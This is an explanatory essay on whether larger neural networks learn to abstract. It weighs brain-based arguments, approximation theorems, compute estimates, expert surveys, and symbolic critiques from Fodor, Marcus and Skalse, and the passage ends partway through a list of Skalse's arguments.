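# Would much larger neural networks learn to abstract? The argument from the brain and the evidence

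## What is being asked, and what counts as abstraction

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, which are loosely modeled on the brain's nerve cells. Every large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is built on such a network, and for several years developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger. Researchers disagree about whether larger networks will also learn to abstract. To abstract is to represent what different cases have in common, in a form that also applies to cases unlike those the learner has seen.

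A common argument is that brains are neural networks and form abstractions, so artificial neural networks will form them too once they are orders of magnitude larger. The usual reply is that brains have learning methods or built-in structure that a network cannot gain just by being larger.

### How a network learns

A single unit does very little. It takes in numbers, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f, which might, for instance, turn every negative sum into zero:

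output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The strengths w and the offset b are parameters. The units are arranged in layers, each layer feeding the next, and the parameters of all the units determine what the network does. The function f must be nonlinear. If its graph were a straight line, extra layers would add nothing, because the whole stack would compute a single weighted sum.

Training sets a network's parameters by reducing a number called the loss. Suppose a network has to predict each next syllable in a string. It starts with random parameters and gives every candidate syllable a probability. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicted the next piece of text. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of one half for the right syllable gives a loss of 1, one eighth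 gives 3, and certainty gives 0. After each batch of examples, the training program works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The procedure contains no instruction to find rules or concepts, so any that appear are a by-product of lowering the loss.

Scaling means increasing a network's parameters, training data or training computation, usually by factors of ten. Developers tend to increase all three together. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, while its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion and learned from far more of the internet. So if GPT-3 can do something that GPT-2 could not, we can't tell from comparing them whether the extra parameters or the extra text made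 the difference.

### A rule or a table

A simple example of abstraction comes from syllable strings that psychologists have tried on infants. "Ga ti ga" has the pattern ABA, in which the third syllable repeats the first (s₃ = s₁). "Ga ti ti" has the pattern ABB, in which the third repeats the second (s₃ = s₂). These rules are abstract because neither refers to any particular syllable.

A network trained on four ABA strings (ga ti ga, ga na ga, li ti li, li na li) can get every third syllable right in two ways. It can learn the rule of copying the first syllable, or it can memorize a two-row table that gives ga after an opening ga and li after an opening li. Both solutions fit the training strings equally well, but they give different results when the network has to complete "wo fe". A network that learned the rule finishes with wo, but one that memorized the table has no row for wo, so it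 guesses, or falls back on ga or li because it has seen no other endings.

A learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit its data equally well, pushes it towards one solution or the other. The bias may come from the layout of the network, from the training procedure or, in an animal, from evolution. The data matter too, and their diversity (how many different items, combinations and rules they contain) matters separately from the number of examples. Repeating the same four strings a million times leaves the table at two rows. A thousand different opening syllables would need a thousand rows, while the copying rule would stay as short as before. Adding parameters has no such obvious effect, because a bigger network has more room for both the copying mechanism and the table.

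### Three claims inside one argument

The everyday argument treats three claims as one, though they can fail separately. The possibility claim is that some network of neurons can form abstractions. In the syllable example, this means that some setting of the parameters makes the network copy the first syllable, whatever it is. The learnability claim is that a practical training method can find such a network from available data. The sufficiency claim is that enlarging present systems, with no new method, can produce abstraction.

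A copying network might exist even if every known training method learns the table instead. Or a future method might easily find the copying network where today's method fails even on a network a thousand times larger. The sufficiency claim is related to the strong form of what researchers call the scaling hypothesis; the weak form holds only that larger networks keep improving. The fact that brains abstract is direct evidence for the possibility claim, but most of the disagreement is about sufficiency. Arguing from possibility to sufficiency requires further premises about how brains and artificial networks learn.

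### Three tests

One test of whether a network has learned the ABA rule is to look for the same internal state across different instances of the rule. A network's internal state is the pattern of activity over its units, in effect a long list of numbers. The whole list need not match for "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo", since the network may also have to represent which syllables it received. But some part of the list should depend on the pattern and not on the syllables. This is harder to achieve than it looks, because "ga ti ga" matches "ga ti ti" in two positions out of three and has no syllable in common with "wo fe wo". A network that groups sequences by surface resemblance will wrongly pair "ga ti ga" with "ga ti ti".

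Another test is whether the network keeps roles separate from the items that fill them. In "ga ti ga", ga fills role A and ti fills role B. Swapping them gives "ti ga ti", which still follows ABA. A learner that only counts syllables cannot distinguish "ti ga ti" from "ga ti ti", because both contain one ga and two ti's, even though they follow different rules. An internal process that handles roles or variables independently of their fillers is a symbol-like mechanism, by analogy with the x in an equation, which can stand for any number.

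The remaining test is behavioral. It measures success on out-of-distribution cases, meaning cases that differ systematically from the training data. The difference can be small or large. If ga always filled role A in training and ti always filled role B, then "ti ga ti" is a new arrangement of familiar parts, and handling it is compositional generalization. "Wo fe wo" uses new parts, and a high-low-high sequence of tones changes the medium. A network may handle the rearranged syllables but fail on the new ones, so a report that it "generalizes" means little unless it states how far the test cases were from the training data. The tester also has to know what the training data contained, which is easy with four strings but hard with a large part of the internet, where "wo fe wo" appears in papers about infants.

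A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it may sort new strings into ABA and ABB without error by detecting immediate repetition, which ABB strings have and ABA strings lack. Sensitivity to repetition is a modest abstraction, but it is not evidence that the network represents the relation between the first and third positions. Conversely, a network's internal activity may separate the two patterns without affecting its behavior.

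Researchers therefore look inside the network, in three main ways. In linear decoding, they read a property from the network's internal activity with a weighted sum, which they fit on some syllables and test on others. In similarity comparison, they measure which strings produce similar activity and check whether the strings group by rule or by syllable. In intervention, they change the internal activity to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, if they replace the supposed "ABA" activity with its "ABB" counterpart when the network is about to finish "wo fe", it should produce "fe" instead of "wo". Intervention gives the most direct evidence that the network uses what researchers have found in it.

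### What researchers expect

Surveys of researchers mostly ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work. This is different from abstraction, since a network could master rules far more complex than ABA and still fall short of AGI because it lacked, for example, a lasting memory. The answers still indicate how much confidence researchers have in making networks larger.

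In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report that included a survey of its community. Fortune (2025) reported that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. It contrasted this with the optimism of company heads. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems pointing to AGI were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said AGI could arrive as early as 2026.

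AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent were mainly in academia and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, while 31 percent answered those on embodied AI, such as robots. The 76 percent is therefore probably a share of a smaller, self-selected group.

One of the reasoning questions, on how large a part symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic) would have to play in reaching human-level reasoning, is closer to abstraction. In response, 61.8 percent put the minimum at half or more. That is a fairly direct rejection of the sufficiency claim, though it comes from about 160 people.

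A newer survey, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expected year is 2050. This forecast covers every route to AGI, including methods not yet invented, so an expert can hold it and still think that size alone will fail.

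*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates whether scaling will keep bringing gains from whether those gains will be enough for general intelligence. It also found that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. The research organization RAND published the study, and language models drafted most of it under human direction.

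Opinion was still divided late in 2026. In November, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reported that scaling is hitting limits, according to Stanford's hundred-year study of AI. A few weeks earlier, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it. This is a reason to discount expert pessimism somewhat, including the AAAI figure. It is a weaker reason to credit the progress to size, because Todd attributes it to several sources, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and extra computation when answering.

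The individual skeptics doubt different things. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the idea that scaling LLMs will lead to human-level AI. But the system he proposes is also a neural network, one that learns to predict compressed, more abstract descriptions of the world rather than raw words or pixels. So he accepts the possibility claim but favors a different way of learning. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, has less faith in networks on their own. He told Transformer that LLMs are like a very dense net, in which more data and parameters tighten the mesh but some holes always remain. He proposes joining the language model to a symbolic procedure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing.

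Such doubts are older than the current models. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, a computational neuroscientist called general AI "very unlikely" with the approaches of the time and put it more than fifty years away. The neuroscientist pointed out that growth that looks exponential may later level off, and that every advance depends on many separate steps, any of which could fail and limit progress. The neuroscientist also expected general intelligence to need embodied agents that learn and perceive at the same time, which is a change of method.

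Another of the neuroscientist's reasons, more closely related to abstraction, was that the image and language systems of 2022 broke down when people pushed them beyond their usual conditions. Researchers could alter an image in ways that hardly affect human vision and get a very strange answer from the network, which made the neuroscientist worry that such systems "are not really doing what we think they're doing". A network that represented what pictures of cats have in common should still recognize a cat after such changes. Still, the neuroscientist admitted that not wanting to do that kind of work might be a source of bias, and said it "remains to be seen" whether more computing power would fix these problems.

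## What the existence of brains shows about artificial networks

The argument from brains to larger artificial networks has four steps:

1. People form abstractions, and their brains do the work.
2. Artificial units, in large enough numbers, can do whatever neurons contribute to this work, so some artificial network could form abstractions too (the possibility claim).
3. Training can find such a network (the learnability claim).
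4. Present training methods would find it, and present networks fall short only because they are too small (the sufficiency claim).

Unless artificial units can stand in for neurons, the existence of brains doesn't support the claim that an artificial network can abstract. Brains are much weaker evidence that training would teach a network to abstract, or that making it larger would be enough. Brains learn from experience, so some learning process works, but it may differ from the one that trains language models.

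A few people reject even the possibility claim. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the research funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) assumes that a powerful enough computer could perform any cognitive task a brain can. He notes that most scientists share this assumption but some dispute it. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, so the assumption does not cover consciousness.

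### Ten steps in a tenth of a second

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, arrived at a more exact version of the argument in about 2010, when it was still unclear whether large networks with many layers would work. He recalled it in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from early 2020. Neurons are slow. If one fires at most about 100 times a second, then in a tenth of a second it fires about ten times:

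100 firings per second × 0.1 second = 10 firings

A person can recognize an object in a tenth of a second. In that time, a signal can pass through a chain of only about ten neurons, because each must wait for the one before it. The brain must therefore recognize the object in about ten successive steps, though millions of neurons may work in parallel at each step. A layer of an artificial network also performs one step with many units working in parallel, so a network of ten layers should be able to recognize the object too.

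The rate of 100 firings a second is a round number. Carlsmith cites recordings in which some human neurons reached 338, which would allow about 34 steps. Developers can easily build a network with 34 layers, so the higher rate barely affects the argument. Sutskever spoke of 10 or 15 layers in an interview with David Beyer for the publisher O'Reilly, where he also called the argument old and remembered seeing it in a paper from the early 1980s.

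The calculation limits the number of steps but not the number of units in each step. It also applies to a brain that has already learned. A person who has seen cups for years can recognize one in a tenth of a second, but that speed doesn't show how those years set the connections. The argument thus supports only the possibility claim, and only for quick perception.

Sutskever had separate reasons to believe that training would work. In 2010 his colleague James Martens had trained a ten-layer network from scratch. Also, according to the theory of the time, a network with more training examples than parameters would not overfit, that is, memorize its examples and fail on new ones. If a network can represent a good solution, Sutskever told Beyer, "then it's only a matter of getting the data and training it". His main doubt was whether there would be enough computing power. In 2012 he used the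 approach to win an image-recognition contest, as Simonite recounts in *Ilya Sutskever, 29*. This experiment gave evidence that networks could learn vision tasks, which no calculation about neurons could have given.

### Why minutes of thought need something more

Somebody who works on a puzzle for five minutes has time for 30,000 successive steps at the same rate. Neither a ten-layer network nor a hundred-layer one can match that in one pass. Sutskever told Beyer that "depth is the sequential part", and widening the layers doesn't add steps, because the extra units work in parallel.

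Brains get their extra steps by reusing the same neurons. A recurrent network also does this, repeatedly updating an internal state through the same connections. A ten-layer network that runs 3,000 times therefore performs 30,000 steps without extra parameters.

Language models gain steps in a similar way when they write out their reasoning. GPT-2, for instance, has 48 layers and passes through all of them to produce each piece of text, so it performs 30,000 steps to produce 625 pieces. Each new piece becomes part of the input to the next pass, and the last layer's result can reach the first layer only through that piece. The text therefore has to carry the intermediate results, and a model gains nothing from the additional steps if the text it writes is useless.

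So for slow thinking, the comparison with brains supports longer running time as much as it supports larger networks. Developers can provide that time through test-time computation, which is computation done while answering. Not every abstraction needs it. Copying the first syllable of "wo fe" takes very few steps, so a lack of time can't explain a network's failure to do it. Working out an unfamiliar rule by trying one guess after another may take thousands of steps.

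### What the approximation theorems prove

Mathematics offers support for the possibility claim that doesn't depend on brains at all. The universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved from the late 1980s on, concern networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Take any continuous function f (one without jumps), any closed and bounded region K of inputs, and any permitted error ε, however small. Then there is a network g for which

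|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K

The only condition on the units is that the function each applies to its sum must not be a polynomial. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, an online textbook, summarizes the result by saying that neural networks can compute any function, at least approximately. One way to see why is to divide the region into small cells and let a few units produce the right output for each cell. The error shrinks as the cells get smaller.

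The theorem does not guarantee that a network will abstract. A network that treats each cell separately is a lookup table, like the memorized table of syllables, and it can give the right answer everywhere in K without representing anything the cells have in common. The theorem also does not cover inputs outside K, where the hardest out-of-distribution tests lie.

The required size can also be absurd. With ten cells along each input, two inputs need 100 cells and ten inputs need ten billion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls this an exponential grid cost. Smoother functions are cheaper. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a sufficient number of units grows in proportion to

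ε^(−d/k)

where d is the number of inputs and k measures smoothness, roughly how many times one can differentiate the function. With ten inputs and a permitted error of 0.1, this comes to about ten billion units for k = 1 but only about 100 for k = 5, leaving aside a constant factor. The mathematician Andrew Barron identified a class of functions for which the error shrinks at a rate that does not worsen as inputs multiply. Depth helps as well. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) credits Guido Montúfar with showing that the number of straight pieces from which a network can build its function grows exponentially with its layers.

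The brain is an example of a network whose size is known to be enough, which the theorems don't provide. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. If each fiber's signal were divided into ten levels, a grid with a cell for every combination would need 10 to the power of a million cells, yet people make sense of what they see with roughly 100 billion neurons. The functions that brains compute must therefore have a lot of structure that a compact network can use.

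Neither brains nor theorems show that training will find the compact network. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a skeptical paper, concedes that networks are not limited by their capacity to represent the right function. It objects that an existence proof does not guarantee that training on finite data will ever reach the right parameters. The theorists agree, and *From Approximation to Emergence* separates the existence and size of good networks from which network a training method selects.

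### One neuron, many units

Sutskever treated a neuron and an artificial unit as roughly the same thing in his calculation, and said in the podcast interview that he had simply assumed this. Real neurons are more complicated than artificial units. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, receives thousands of signals along branches called dendrites, and signals that arrive close together on a branch can amplify one another before they reach the cell body.

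Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the difference by training artificial networks to imitate single neurons. The simplest textbook neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. A network with one hidden unit predicted its firing almost perfectly. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to imitate a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, however deep or wide the researchers made them. A network that took recent input history into account, with seven layers of 128 channels each, scored 0.991 at predicting, millisecond by millisecond, whether the simulated neuron would fire, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

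Most of the difficulty in imitating the neuron came from NMDA receptors, molecules whose effect depends on the voltage around them and therefore on the activity of neighboring connections. Without them, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. According to *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research center, imitating the full neuron takes 600 to 900 classical artificial units.

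This result complicates the ten-step argument. If each of the ten steps involves a seven-layer computation, the equivalent artificial network might need 70 layers rather than ten. A 70-layer network can still be built, so the possibility claim holds.

However, matching a neuron may take a much smaller network than first appeared necessary. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the earlier network was large because its design suited the task badly. They built a recurrent model with memory units that fade slowly, as a neuron's electrical state does. It matched the same simulated neuron with about 53,000 parameters, compared with around ten million in the earlier network, and a version that grouped its inputs into branches needed only about 8,000. A better inductive bias thus reduced the size needed for the same task by about three orders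 of magnitude. When a network fails, it could therefore be a mistake to conclude that it is too small, because the problem may be its design.

Both teams imitated a simulated neuron, because nobody can record all the inputs to a living one at once. Also, a neuron that is hard to predict need not be a powerful computer. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, yet a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the neuron's abilities directly by teaching a real cortical neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more than artificial units.

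### How large is the gap?

The human brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Synapses are the brain's closest equivalent to parameters, since learning changes their strength. The brain has roughly three to four orders of magnitude more synapses than GPT-3 has parameters. Developers mostly keep the sizes of their strongest current models secret, but the gap would be two to three orders of magnitude for a model with a trillion parameters and one to two for a model with ten trillion.

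Carlsmith instead estimates how many arithmetic operations a second would be enough to do what the brain does. His main method multiplies the number of synapses by an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 per second, far below the maximum rate in Sutskever's calculation. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. He then allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent.

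| Quantity | Brain | Artificial system | Shortfall of the artificial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | GPT-3: 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters | About 570 to 5,700 times |
| Operations per second, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | Fugaku supercomputer (2020): 4 × 10¹⁷ | None |
| Operations per second, Carlsmith's cautious limit | 10²¹ | Fugaku supercomputer (2020): 4 × 10¹⁷ | About 2,500 times |

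If Carlsmith's best guess is right, the largest computers had passed the brain in raw speed by 2020. But AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second. Much of the disagreement is about how much biological detail matters. In a 2015 blog post, Tim Dettmers compared a single neuron to a whole image-recognition network and estimated about 10²¹ for the brain. Carlsmith got about 2 × 10²¹ when he multiplied the computation needed for the seven-layer imitation by 100 billion neurons. He gave this figure little weight, partly because a smaller network might do the same job, and Spieler and colleagues later found one.

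Counting connections is also an imperfect way to compare brains with artificial networks. A synapse carries a signal perhaps once a second or less, whereas a model like GPT-3 uses every parameter for each piece of text it reads or writes. Many synapses also help move the body or control breathing, which a language model never has to do. Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough, though a better design might need far fewer.

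All his estimates assume the right software, which "may be very hard to create". For a neural network, that software includes its trained parameters. Training a network also takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network in his study needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that size can matter little without the right settings. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The map shows which neurons connect, but a working simulation also requires knowing what each connection does. That missing information was a bigger obstacle than computing power.

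### Do brains learn by brute fitting?

*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) argues that brains may not need a special way of learning, though skeptics often answer the existence argument by saying they have one. The paper places brains and artificial networks in the same family because both tune enormous numbers of adjustable connections over many examples to do better at some objective, without searching for the rules behind the examples. It calls this direct fit. By its figures, one cubic millimeter of human cortex contains about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable synapses each, or 300 million parameters.

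They illustrated the idea by training a network of about 180,600 parameters on 10,000 points from a sine curve, all with x between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range as well as the true formula did. It failed outside that range, out to 15 in either direction, although anyone who knew the formula could have continued the wave forever. Then they trained the same network on 30,000 points from the whole range between −15 and 15, where the outer parts now followed a random path that no simple formula describes. The network fit the whole curve.

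From this they conclude that dense and varied data can make up for the lack of a rule. With enough experience, almost every new case falls between old ones, so a learner that can only handle such cases will seem to have grasped the principle. Their real-world example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network that trained on 200 million images of 8 million people and could then recognize people it had never seen. They argue that if its training set had contained only Western faces, it would have done badly on East Asian ones, much as people who grew up among one group have trouble recognizing faces from another.

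If they are right, the learnability claim gains support, because an ordinary fitting process would explain much of what brains do. The claim about size gains less support. The two sine experiments used the same network with different data, so the improvement came entirely from the data. The network in the first experiment had not abstracted, since it failed on cases outside its training range. Broader data widened the range and left fewer cases outside it. A network trained on thousands of syllables may complete "wo fe" correctly because some of them sound similar, and still fail on a high-low-high sequence of tones.

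Hasson and colleagues accepted that human thought at its best, such as discovering laws of nature or inventing mathematics, seemed out of reach for direct-fit models. They made that judgment at the time of GPT-2, so it is little guide to present systems. They also left open how far such thinking exceeds fast, automatic processing, and they saw nothing else it could arise from.

The most serious objection to the comparison is that no brain starts from random connections, while the parameters of an artificial network usually start out random. Hasson and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits of the retina are fixed, that many other circuits are ready for use at birth, and that the genome may strongly restrict what the rest can learn. They answer that evolution is itself a blind fitting process, which has run for more than 3.5 billion years. On that view, blind fitting did produce the human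 brain, but much of the fitting took place before the individual was born.

No brain has ever learned from scratch. This doesn't weaken the claim that a neural network can abstract, but it makes it harder to support the claim that one can learn to. A network with random starting parameters has to learn from its training data whatever a newborn inherits. A large part of the internet may make up for the lack of that inheritance, but brains aren't evidence either way. Evolution also changed the wiring, learning rules and goals of brains along with their size, so its success is not evidence that size alone would have been enough.

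## Arguments that size is not the missing ingredient

Even if some network can abstract, training may never find it. Skeptics give several arguments that it won't, however large the network. Most are based on the claim that present networks lack a kind of structure that extra parameters can't supply. The exception is the argument that learning to behave like a person is too hard for a machine of any design.

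### Dogs chase cats

Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity, and in 1988 they used it to argue against neural networks. People can also think endlessly many new thoughts, a property called productivity. The AI researcher Joar Skalse restates the argument in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* and gives the thought that there are no elephants on Jupiter as an example.

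Both properties are easy to explain if thoughts are structures made of symbols. A mind that stores "dogs chase cats" as chase(dogs, cats) has a relation with two slots, so it can fill them in either order. A network doesn't necessarily have this ability. It could have a unit that becomes active for "dogs chase cats" and none for "cats chase dogs." Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network either implements a symbol system, in which case the symbols explain its thinking and the network is just the hardware, or is not a model of the mind.

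That dispute was about psychology. The first possibility is good news for anyone who just wants a network that abstracts. Whether training will produce such a network is still an open question, and the 1988 argument doesn't prove that it won't.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues describe two common reactions from critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn. Some critics built specialized networks that were more systematic than the pair had thought possible. Others pointed out that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. For instance, people's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgment of whether an argument is logically valid, and the same happens in language models.

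### Roles and fillers in four units

The best-known construction of the first sort is the tensor product, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published in 1990. It stores which item fills which role without giving any item or role a unit of its own. Instead, a list of numbers represents each item and each role. To bind an item to a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. It then adds up the results for all the item-role pairs.

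Suppose that ga is (1, 2) and ti is (3, 1), while role A is (1, 1) and role B is (1, −1). Four units are then enough to hold both pairs:

| What the units hold | Activity of the four units |
|---|---|
| ga in role A | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| ti in role B | 3, −3, 1, −1 |
| Sum: ga as A, ti as B | 4, −2, 3, 1 |
| Sum with the roles swapped: ti as A, ga as B | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

In the sums, every unit's activity is a mixture of both syllables, yet the network can recover either one. To find what fills role A, it multiplies each half of the first sum by A's numbers (1, 1), adds, and divides by 2:

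(4 × 1 + (−2) × 1) / 2 = 1

(3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2

The answer is (1, 2), which is ga. The same calculation with B's numbers gives (3, 1), which is ti. Each step is a weighted sum of the kind ordinary units compute, and the weights depend only on the role. The network can therefore read out a new syllable as easily as a familiar one. To complete an ABA string, it only has to read out the syllable in role A.

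A larger network can hold deeper structures, but only if it already uses this scheme. If each word is a list of 1,000 numbers and each role a list of 50, a simple sentence takes 50,000 units (1,000 × 50). A sentence inside another sentence needs roles within roles, which takes 2.5 million (50,000 × 50). Later schemes compress the product to a fixed length, which introduces some error.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that showing a network can be systematic is not enough. People always are, more or less, they argued, and nothing about networks explains why, since one can just as easily build a network that isn't. Smolensky's construction supports the possibility claim better than the approximation theorems do, because it works for fillers far outside any training range. But he chose the lists for the roles himself, so it doesn't show whether a network that starts from random parameters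 will arrive at anything similar. Researchers have since found symbol-like mechanisms in trained language models, so training can apparently produce them at least sometimes.

### Infants and the need for variables

The psychologist Gary Marcus claimed more specifically that a learner needs built-in variables before it can learn rules like ABA. The syllable strings in this debate come from an experiment he and three colleagues published in 1999. Seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to artificial speech that followed either the ABA or the ABB pattern. They then heard strings of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while the researchers measured how long the infants looked toward the source of the sound. Of 16 infants, 15 looked longer when the new strings broke the pattern they had heard.

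Since none of the test syllables had occurred in the first two minutes, the infants couldn't have relied on which syllable follows which. But they might have noticed only that ABB strings contain an immediate repetition. The researchers therefore ran another experiment comparing ABB with AAB, which also contains one, and the infants told those patterns apart too.

Marcus trained simple recurrent networks on the same kind of strings, and they failed on new syllables. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* illustrates why with a fully connected network that has to copy binary numbers, so that 1011 gives 1011, but is trained only on odd numbers. Every odd number ends in 1 in binary, so the unit responsible for the last digit can be right every time in training by always outputting 1, and nothing in training favors copying over this. Given the even number 1010, the network is likely to get the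 last digit wrong.

A network with a thousand times as many units would still have the same training data about the last digit. A network laid out to apply the same connections to every digit would learn to copy by training on the other digits, which do vary, and would then copy the last one too. It would also have fewer parameters than the network that fails.

Several groups answered Marcus with networks that passed the infant test. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network to signal whether each syllable was the same as the one before, using many different syllables. After further training on the infants' strings, it distinguished the two patterns in new syllables. Marcus objected that the trainer's signal for "same" or "different" had given the network the rule it was supposed to discover. Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes built a network with an extra layer. During the test,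 they froze its central connections but let it keep adjusting the connections that linked the new syllables to them.

These networks were tiny, so the exchange provides no evidence about size. Each success came from earlier training or a special layout. The exchange also leaves Marcus's conclusion about infants less secure than his experimental result. The experiment shows that infants can apply a pattern to new syllables, but not whether they were born with that ability. A seven-month-old has heard months of speech, full of repeated sounds, and may have learned to notice sameness from it.

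### Can training supply the bias?

In a sense, developers have already built some of what Marcus asked for into language models. These models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that applies the same connections at every position in the text. Its attention mechanism lets information at one position determine which other positions the network draws on. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to the memory addresses of an ordinary computer, which let a program copy whatever a location contains.

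According to Griffiths and colleagues, though, the layout isn't enough by itself, because networks with new designs still fail to generalize systematically after training on perfectly systematic data. Griffiths and colleagues place more emphasis on meta-learning, in which a network trains on a long series of small learning problems instead of one big one. In one problem, the network might be given "ga ti ga" and "li na li" and have to complete "wo fe" with "wo". In the next, all the syllables would be different and the pattern might be ABB. Memorizing which syllables go together doesn't help, because the pairings change from one problem to the next. To lower its loss, the network has to infer each pattern from the examples in that problem.

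Practice of this kind can change what a learner prefers. The paper describes a network that gets a few labeled pictures and has to decide which other pictures belong to the same category. The network acquires a bias toward shape if the right answers always depend on shape, but with the same pictures it would acquire a bias toward color if the answers depended on color instead. The number of parameters and the layout are the same in both cases.

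The five researchers use such results to challenge the traditional case for symbols in the mind. Psychologists inferred symbols from people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly, and modern networks now do all of this to a considerable degree. For example, about 67 percent of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. If a network can behave this way without built-in symbols, the behavior alone can't prove that people have them. The network may have learned to implement symbols, though, so its behavior doesn't prove that it lacks them.

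They credit the change partly to size, but also to the transformer, larger and broader training sets, and new training methods. They note that meta-learning has improved compositional generalization even in small models. Their account therefore counts against both the view that variables must be built in and the view that size produced the change. It does support the sufficiency claim in one respect, because that claim is about enlarging present systems, which already get some practice at meta-learning. A language model constantly encounters passages whose pattern it has to pick up from the first few lines, so training on ordinary text can serve as a kind of meta-learning.

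Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap between people and networks. Changes in capitalization or spelling can alter a model's answer to a dangerous request, which is more like Fodor and Pylyshyn's piecemeal mind than a systematic one. Language models also need orders of magnitude more words than a child, and Griffiths and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack some human biases. All the successful networks learned from material that symbolic systems had produced, such as language, computer code and mathematics. They leave open whether a network could develop the same abilities without so much of this material.

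### Lookup tables and ladders

Skalse wrote his post shortly after the release of ChatGPT to collect the arguments against scaling, not to give his own view. He first challenges the usual argument for scaling. According to that argument, a system good enough at predicting text could do any intellectual task, because one can turn the task into a question and have the system predict the answer. Since prediction improves smoothly as models grow, a large enough model should predict text well enough to do this.

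According to the post, even the first GPT model predicted the next word more accurately than people do, but it was nowhere near as intelligent as a person. So human-level prediction is not enough for human-level intelligence, and nobody knows how much better the predictions have to be.

The other difficulty is that a lookup table would pass the same test. With enough text and memory, a program that stored every passage it had seen, along with the word that came next, would also eventually predict as well as anything can. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible passages of ten words, far too many to store. Continued improvement is therefore not enough to support the sufficiency claim. Performance has to reach the required level with an amount of data and computation that somebody can obtain. Skalse compares the optimist to someone who notices that a ladder's height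 grows in proportion to the material used, and proposes to reach the moon with a very long one.

He supports this with examples of methods that did well on one version of a task and then stopped improving. Decision trees, which sort things by a series of yes-or-no questions, can label 45 percent of the pictures in a standard test correctly but have no way to reach 99 percent. These examples are a reason for caution about any method, but we can't tell from them which methods will stop improving, and neural networks have kept improving for a good deal longer than decision trees did.

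### Would the same arguments rule out brains?

Four of Skalse's arguments are about what networks lack:

- Networks don't represent thoughts in a language-like structure, which is Fodor's argument again.
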